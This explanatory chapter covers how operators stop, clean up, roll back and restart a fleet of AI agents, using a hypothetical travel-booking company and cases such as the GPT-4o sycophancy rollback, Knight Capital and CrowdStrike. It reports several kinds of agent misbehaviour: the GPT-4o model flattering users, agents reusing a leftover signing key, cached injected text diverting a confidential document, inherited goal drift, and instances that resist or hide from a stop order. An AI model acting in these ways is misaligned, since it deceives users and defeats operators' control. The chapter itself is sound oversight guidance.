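An order form does nothing until someone processes it. Other leftovers can act by themselves, let someone act or stop other people from working.

| Leftover | Danger | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Account | An agent or outsider can log in again | Disable the account, end its sessions and check what it created |
| Key or token | Any program that holds it can act | Revoke it and any credentials made with it |
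| Scheduled job | It may start a new agent or repeat an action | Disable it and check whether anyone needs it |
| Message to another agent | The recipient may carry on the work | Delete it if unread, otherwise check the recipient |
| Lock or reservation | It may keep others from using a file, record or room | Confirm that its owner has ended, check the half-done work, then release it |

Cleanup starts with accounts and keys, because a program that still has access can recreate a scheduled job as soon as someone deletes it. In July, agents in another of OpenAI's test runs used a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. Disabling an account at this stage is usually better than deleting it, because investigators may need its records.

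After staff revoke the agents' token, they still need access to cancel bad bookings. They use a separate repair credential that no agent has ever held.

Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to access and credentials as "hard to recover", one step short of irreversible. If Dana's agent has given a stranger access to the company's customer list, the company can revoke that access within seconds, but the stranger may already have copied the list.

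A lock stops two programs from changing the same thing at once. If an operator deletes a lock while the program holding it is still running, another program can start and the two may corrupt each other's work. Developers can make locks expire, as leases do, so that an agent that has stopped running does not block others indefinitely. But an expired lock doesn't mean the work is complete, so the next program still has to check.

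An operator can easily delete a message that no agent has read, but once an agent has read it, the operator has to trace its effects, as with a faulty price list.

### Why restoring the agent's state is not enough

*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can only partly restore the outside world. Restoring an agent from a saved copy can make it look as if its later actions never happened, but removing steps from the transcript does not undo the files it wrote or the requests it sent.

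Shah and Kathrotia, who make this point about the transcript, list several other things a complete rollback must handle. The harness has to delete or mark the abandoned steps in the session history, or the agent may load them again later. It also has to remove anything the agent saved to long-term memory during those steps. Otherwise Dana's agent could return to a point before it bought her ticket and still remember that the trip is booked.

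Permissions need separate records as well. Suppose staff approve one flight, the agent buys it, and the harness then restores the agent to just before the purchase. If the approval's use was recorded only in the deleted part of the transcript, the agent can use the approval again. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend counting the uses of each approval in a store that the agent can't change and rollbacks don't affect.

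*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a gateway for restored agents that keeps its own log of irreversible actions. When an agent makes a request after a restore, a language model compares it with the log. If the agent asks to buy Dana's ticket again, the gateway returns the original confirmation without contacting the airline. If the request differs in an important detail, such as the passenger or the amount, the gateway blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. This would prevent many of the repeated actions that Khan found when frameworks resumed a run. However, the language model could misjudge whether two requests are the same, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists only demonstrations on a prototype as evidence for the system.

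As mentioned earlier, abandoned text can also survive in the model server's cache. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, ran the experiment in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases:

1. An agent had to send a confidential document to an approved finance desk.
2. During a tentative piece of work, it read text that named an unauthorized recipient.
3. The application rejected that work and deleted it from the transcript, but the server kept the cached computation.
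4. The application asked the agent to finish the task. In 25 cases, the agent sent the document to the unauthorized recipient.

To confirm that the deleted name was responsible, Zhang and Yang replaced it in the cached text with neutral words of the same length. All 25 failures disappeared. In seven of the 25, the deleted text had mentioned the recipient but contained no instructions for the agent.

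The experiment tested seven fairly small open models, three of which never failed. Newer commercial models might resist better, though Zhang and Yang found no simple link with size. Many servers avoid the fault because they reuse cached work only for text in the new request. An operator who doesn't know how a provider's cache works can start a new session and send the corrected transcript from the beginning.

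Restoring files and databases is difficult for a different reason, because other people may have changed them since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's change worked in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were to the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

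Undoing the latest change can remove someone else's work instead of the agent's. In one test, a colleague had committed work to Git after the agent did. A command to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. An operator therefore has to specify the agent's change, and check that nobody has built on it, before reversing anything.

*EvoUndo* (2026) found the same weakness in a test on agents' harnesses. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 attempts to undo one change while keeping a later one. Snapshots are most useful for a sandbox that only one agent has used, which is one reason to give each agent its own sandbox.

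### How well undo systems work

Few agent systems provide a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Systems with rollback mostly combine snapshots of local files with compensating actions for everything else.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies sagas to agents. It logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a step fails, ordinary code first retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, the code calls the offsetting tools for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. A language model chooses the pairs only if the developers haven't specified them.

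The hardest test resembled the travel company's situation. An agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the system failed all three runs too. Three runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but these results give no reason to expect that a stronger model will solve the problem.

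A more basic weakness in the design is that if the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool had no effect to undo. The system would then leave an email to Dana's colleagues off the list of things to repair. For a fleet, it is safer to assume that an unfamiliar action had an effect and that a person needs to look at it.

An undo system can also take unnecessary actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of actions and reverses them, and SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the work and its compensations (the actions that undo it) in advance. Perera and colleagues tested a repaired version of SagaLLM on a scheduling job that had become impossible. Without a limit on its planning, the system ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. Like other actions, compensations should pass through a gateway,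 which should limit their number, and the operator needs to be able to stop them.

Guo and colleagues' system avoids some of these problems by refusing any request that it can't undo. For a database, it saves the old values in the same transaction that changes them, and can restore them later. In their tests, saving these values and taking snapshots of local files made tasks take between 1 and 3 per cent longer. They didn't measure how often the undo succeeded. Their prototype covers databases but not airlines or email, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

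*Cordon* (2026) describes a system designed to leave less to undo. The agent works on a private copy of its files, and the system holds its external actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. If an operator stops the agent before then, the system discards the copy and cancels the waiting actions. If the system crashes while sending actions, it resends one that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves that action for a person to review.

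In 15 trials of five prepared failures, *Cordon* undid the failed work every time, and the task could then continue. Restoring the files with Git never allowed the task to continue, because it left behind the new files the failed step had created. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials. The trials involved local files and no language model, so they don't show how well the system would handle a half-finished booking.

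An outbox suits emails and reports better than purchases. Dana's agent may need the airline's confirmation before it can choose a hotel, and the fare may rise while the purchase is held. The travel company could hold all its agents' emails until the end of each task, send purchases immediately with idempotency keys, and reserve rooms with free cancellation. After a stop, its staff would mainly have to refund tickets.

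## Rolling back to an earlier version and restarting

Refunding the travel company's bad bookings doesn't prevent new ones. If Tuesday's release caused the mistakes, the company will probably want to return its agents to Monday's version. It also has to decide what to do with the instances launched with Tuesday's version, and make sure none of them is still acting when the fleet restarts.

### What a version includes

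An agent's behavior depends on its model, standing instructions, harness and tool descriptions. Rolling back only one of these can produce an untested combination. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. The company may need to restore tool versions, feature settings and the rules for routing requests, and to check that the earlier version can read the agents' current memory.

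A hosted service can make part of a rollback easy. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) describes an agent on Anthropic's service that sends support tickets to the right team. Version 1 routed 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. A new rule in version 2 reduced the number of correctly routed billing tickets from four out of five to two. The service keeps every version, so rolling back the instructions only means requesting version 1 again.

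However, a program that gives the agent's ID without a version number gets the newest version, which is still version 2. The travel company should have all its programs read the version number from one shared setting, so staff can change it in one place.

Staff should also check which version is handling requests. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which covers updates to AI-controlled robots, describes how a badly written rollback can mark a new version's trial as failed but leave that version active.

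### Instances that have already started

The company can let running instances finish on the version they started with, switch them to another version mid-task, or end them and start again.

Letting the agents finish avoids mixing versions, but they keep running with the fault. Temporal, the workflow engine that Khan tested, calls jobs that stay on one version "pinned". Its *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* warns that switching back to a good version redirects only new jobs. Pinned jobs stay on the bad version until someone moves them. Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* gives agents that sleep for weeks between interactions as an example of long-running work, and such agents could take a long time to finish. Waiting is reasonable if Tuesday's version writes clumsy emails, but not if it books the wrong dates.

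Switching versions mid-task saves the work already done if the other version can read it. Temporal rebuilds a job's state by replaying its recorded history through the code. If version 1 can't replay a history that version 2 wrote, the job gets stuck, according to *Worker versioning and workflow routing*, a thread on Temporal's forum. The thread suggests moving such jobs forward to a repaired version 2.1 that can read the history, or resetting them so that version 1 can run them. Temporal also lets some long jobs change version when they save their progress and begin a new history.

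Ending an instance and starting a new one discards the faulty transcript, but the new instance may repeat actions the old one completed. Temporal's guide calls a job restartable if it can safely run again from the beginning, and tells the team that owns the job to record in advance whether it is. Dana's agent is restartable while it compares fares but not after it has bought her ticket.

With 4,000 instances, staff can't judge each one separately. Temporal notes that most teams sort affected jobs by type and make a cautious assumption about each batch. The travel company might do this:

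| State of the instance | What to do |
|---|---|
| Still comparing fares | End it and start again on Monday's version |
| Waiting for a customer, with no sign of bad data | Switch it if Monday's version can read the transcript |
| Has paid for something | Start a new instance with a list of purchases that staff have checked with the airline and hotels |
| Has saved wrong prices or dates | Clean its memory before starting again |

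The restart command can also cause repeats. In Temporal, an operator can safely repeat the commands that move running jobs, because a job no longer matches the search after it has moved. But the command that restarts closed jobs ends the previous restart and begins another each time it is run. Temporal advises running it once per batch, after the bad version has no jobs left.

### Running an earlier version on later work

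Switching versions can change the meaning of data an agent has already collected. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scores transactions for fraud from 0 to 10. The tool returns 8, meaning the transaction is highly suspicious. Before the model sees the result, the company installs a version of the tool whose scale runs from 0 to 100. The model reads 8 as a low score and lets the transaction through, with no error message.

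Rolling back would cause the opposite mistake. On the later scale, a score of 8 means a transaction is nearly clean, but the earlier version would treat it as highly suspicious. Similarly, an approval that staff gave under one policy could count under another. Van Dongen and Guardiani propose keeping every version unchanged and pinning each run to the version it started on. Their company, Restate, sells software that does this. The approach makes sense for ordinary updates, but runs that started on a faulty version need an exception.

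An agent's memory can be harder to carry over than its tool results. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, answer questions about 48 invented histories. When the models used free-form notes, Qwen answered 47 per cent of questions correctly from its own notes but only 34 per cent from Llama's. Llama answered 38 per cent correctly from its own notes and 48 per cent from Qwen's. When both models stored facts in a fixed format, accuracy was almost the same whichever model had written them.

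Rewriting the notes didn't help much, because most of the errors with notes came from facts that the writer had left out. It didn't restore 90 per cent of the reader's normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, Qwen could rebuild its memory to that standard in 34 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of output space. An operator should therefore keep the original histories, where privacy rules allow, and check in advance that the earlier model can use them.

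A rollback can also break memory search. Many agents find old notes by comparing numerical codes that a separate model assigns to each text. If Tuesday's release changed that model, a rollback could leave two incompatible kinds of code in the same index. In Goyal and Ray's test, recoding the whole index with a better model raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while recoding half of it added only 5 points. The search kept returning results, so nothing alerted the user. After a rollback, the company should rebuild the index with a single model.

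Rolling back the model may not remove the behavior that prompted the rollback. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave models histories that other models had written while shopping, planning trips or searching the web. The models tended to copy the habits in them. On the shopping tasks, a large Qwen model normally mentioned budgets and checking more often than a small one. When it was given the small model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the small model did.

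Summarizing the history reduced this copying but also lowered task completion. When the small Qwen model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6 per cent of the remaining tasks with the full history and 14.7 per cent with a summary.

The habits in that study were harmless, but unsafe ones may carry over too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock market. Models that kept to their goal under pressure often abandoned it when they continued a transcript from a weaker agent, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. If Tuesday's agents had stopped checking dates, Monday's version might also skip the check, because the transcript it continued would be full of examples of skipping it.

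Whether the transcript is worth keeping also depends on which model is better at the job. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran 58,000 trials on coding tasks, changing models partway through most of them. When a weaker Claude model took over from a stronger one, it kept half of the stronger model's advantage when given the full transcript and 28 per cent when given only the edited files. For a pair of GPT models, the figures were 79 and 53 per cent.

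In the other direction, from a weaker Claude model to a stronger one, keeping the old transcript made results worse. The stronger model solved 69 per cent of tasks at an average cost of $1.61 when it continued the weaker model's work. When it discarded that work and started again, it solved 79 per cent for $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned attempt. *AgentBaton* (2026) also found that the best way to pass on the work depends on the direction of the switch.

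A company that withdraws a capable but dangerous model will usually move to a weaker one, and will lose useful guidance if it discards the transcripts. If it withdraws an update that made the agents worse, a fresh start may be cheaper and work better. But the coding tasks involved no purchases, and a travel-booking agent that starts afresh still needs a checked list of purchases already made. When the fault is a safety problem, it seems reasonable to accept some loss of performance in order to discard the suspect transcript.

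### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions |
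| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins returning ChatGPT to the earlier model |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

OpenAI changed the instructions to reduce the harm quickly, but it does not say how long the change took to reach users. It spent a day on the full rollback to keep the service stable. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 29 April that the rollback had finished for free users but not yet for paying ones.

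According to a comparison Willison published, the model's original instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. An OpenAI employee called the new wording an "antidote". OpenAI later attributed the flattery more to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. New instructions could reduce the problem, but the cause was probably still in the weights.

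Operators should use a quick partial measure while the slower rollback is under way. For the travel company, blocking purchases at the gateway would be better than giving the agents new instructions, which they could ignore.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

On 1 August 2012, an incomplete software update caused the American stockbroker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

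Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

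When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. An earlier change had disabled its check for whether an order was complete, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag meant for the new code, and that flag now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

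Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have found the missed server, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The main lesson for rolling back a fleet is to disconnect it from outside systems before changing its version. If Knight had done this, a mistaken rollback would have wasted some time but would not have caused more trades.

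### CrowdStrike in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the file had crashed more than eight million devices by then.

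The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. But many that had received it crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart these computers on a wired network, which would connect sooner than Wi-Fi and give the replacement more time to download. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key.

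CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in little more than an hour, but it took up to ten days to bring the machines back.

A rollback should not depend on the faulty software to install the earlier version. If Tuesday's version of the harness crashes at startup, it can't read a setting to load Monday's. A separate program on the host should choose which version to start.

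### Checking that the fleet has stopped

Before restarting, the travel company needs evidence that nothing from the faulty fleet is still acting. It can recheck the records it used to find unregistered instances: the model provider's log of inference under the affected version, the gateway's log, and the airline's and email provider's logs of credential use. It should also look for new bookings, accounts, machines and sent emails, which could reveal actions taken with a credential nobody knew about.

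All these records should come from systems that the agents can't alter. In July, for example, agents had administrator rights over Artifactory, so its logs would have been a poor basis for confirming the stop.

The company should include refused requests in its logs. After it revokes a token, no bookings made with that token should succeed, but a refused attempt shows that some program is still trying to use it. The company should also test the logs by sending a harmless request along each route and checking that it appears. Otherwise, if a log is broken, staff could wrongly conclude that the agents have stopped sending requests.

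Dashboards can suggest that work has ended when it hasn't. Anthropic's hosted service has a "rescheduling" status for sessions that have hit a temporary error and will retry automatically. An operator who counts only running sessions would miss these. Temporal's search index can also lag, so a single search for affected jobs may not find them all. Temporal recommends repeating the search and the recovery until the version's status is "drained", meaning that all jobs pinned to it have closed and no new ones are expected.

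The checks have to last longer than the longest lease, token lifetime or gap between runs of a scheduled job. If the company's tokens last 15 minutes but one agent has scheduled a weekly report, an hour without activity proves little. Staff can shorten the wait by cancelling every scheduled job they find, but an agent may have set one up somewhere they haven't looked.

Some survivors act at irregular times, for example when a customer replies. If an agent acts once every m hours on average, at random, the chance that it does nothing during a watch of t hours is

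e^(−t/m)

If an agent acts every 20 seconds, ten minutes without activity is ample evidence that it has stopped. An agent that acts once a day on average has to be watched for longer, because if it is still running, the chance of missing it is 37 per cent after one day and 5 per cent after three.

A business that cannot wait that long can make an earlier restart safer by giving the new instances new credentials and a new version label, while keeping the old credentials blocked. Any later activity under the old label or credentials must then come from an old instance that survived the stop or from someone who has stolen a credential. This compromise suits faults such as wrong dates. If agents may have resisted the stop, the business should wait for the full period.

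### Restarting in stages

The first step in a restart is to remove whatever caused the stop. OpenAI rebuilt a server before it resumed its tests on 7 July, but the same model then took the same test. The company should be able to explain what it has changed and why the fault should not return.

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports one recommended sequence for releasing a new version. The developer replays recorded tasks, runs the agent in a sandbox, tries it on a small share of real work, gets an independent review, and then releases it more widely. The developer sets the rollback criteria in advance. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a service that starts each new version on 1 to 5 per cent of its traffic and monitors measures such as the error rate.

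Anthropic makes ordinary updates to its research agents by gradually shifting traffic from the old version to the new one while both run, according to Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of a company post. After a safety stop, however, the faulty version has to stay off, so customers whose agents haven't been restarted need to wait or get help from staff.

A small group of agents must run long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose each of the travel company's agents makes five bookings an hour, and a remaining fault spoils one booking in 1,000. The company needs about 3,000 bookings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one spoiled booking (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95).

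| Share of the fleet | Agents | Time to make 3,000 bookings | Expected bad bookings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 15 hours | 0.2 |
| 5% | 200 | 3 hours | 1 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 36 minutes | 5 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 9 minutes | 20 |

If the company restarts 1 per cent of the fleet first, it has plenty of time to notice a bad booking before there are many more. Restarting the whole fleet at once would produce the first bad booking sooner, but if staff took two hours to notice, they would have about 40 bookings to repair.

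Monitoring helps only if it measures the relevant behavior. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The travel company should therefore compare the dates on each new ticket with the customer's request, because wrong dates caused the stop.

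The same stages should apply to changes in instructions, tool descriptions and settings. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update that did not go through those stages, and CrowdStrike later promised to release such files gradually too.

Some faults appear only when many agents run together. A group of 4,000 agents might overload a service and find each other's messages, even if a group of 40 never did either. The company should therefore pause at every stage of the restart to check the agents, including whether they are communicating with each other, even if the first group worked perfectly.

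The last stage adds 3,000 agents. If they all start at once, they could overload the services they need, as restarting programs did during Google's 2025 outage. Each harness can instead wait a random time of up to 15 minutes, which gives an average of 3.3 starts a second. By chance, six or more agents will still start in about one second out of eight, so a service that can handle only five a second needs a short queue.

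### What to measure in a drill

A drill can reveal problems with stopping and restarting before an emergency does. The travel company could run one with real instances and test accounts at the airline, while some agents are making purchases and others are asleep. Suppose it gets these results with 4,000 instances, each of which acts every 20 seconds until it stops:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
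| Time to stop 50 per cent | 20 seconds |
| Time to stop 99 per cent | 100 seconds |
| Time to stop all known instances | 16 minutes |
| Instances that the stop order missed | 8 |
| Actions that took effect after the order | 5,374 |

Staff should measure each instance's stopping time from the stop order to its last action in the outside records, not to the harness's acknowledgement. They should record separately how long they took to decide.

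The company also needs to know which instances caused the later effects. If the eight missed instances kept working for the full 16 minutes, they took 384 actions, about 7 per cent of the total, although they made up only 0.2 per cent of the fleet. The other 3,992 took the remaining 4,990 actions, which implies an average delay of 25 seconds. In this drill, shortening the ordinary delay would prevent more actions than finding the missed instances faster. Finding them faster could matter more if they were making payments while the rest only searched for fares.

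The drill should continue through the rollback and restart. Staff can measure how long the earlier version takes to reach every host, how many instances start on the wrong version, and how many purchases the restarted agents repeat. They should also practice with the control server unavailable and with a harness that crashes at startup.

To test its checks for survivors, the company can plant 20 harmless instances that are missing from the register. Suppose staff find 16 of the 20 (80 per cent) and eight real instances that the order missed. If real survivors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about ten (8 ÷ 0.8), so two may still be running. The estimate would be too low if survivors were hiding, because they would be harder to find. The company should record the time to stop the whole fleet as unknown until it has accounted for the possible survivors.
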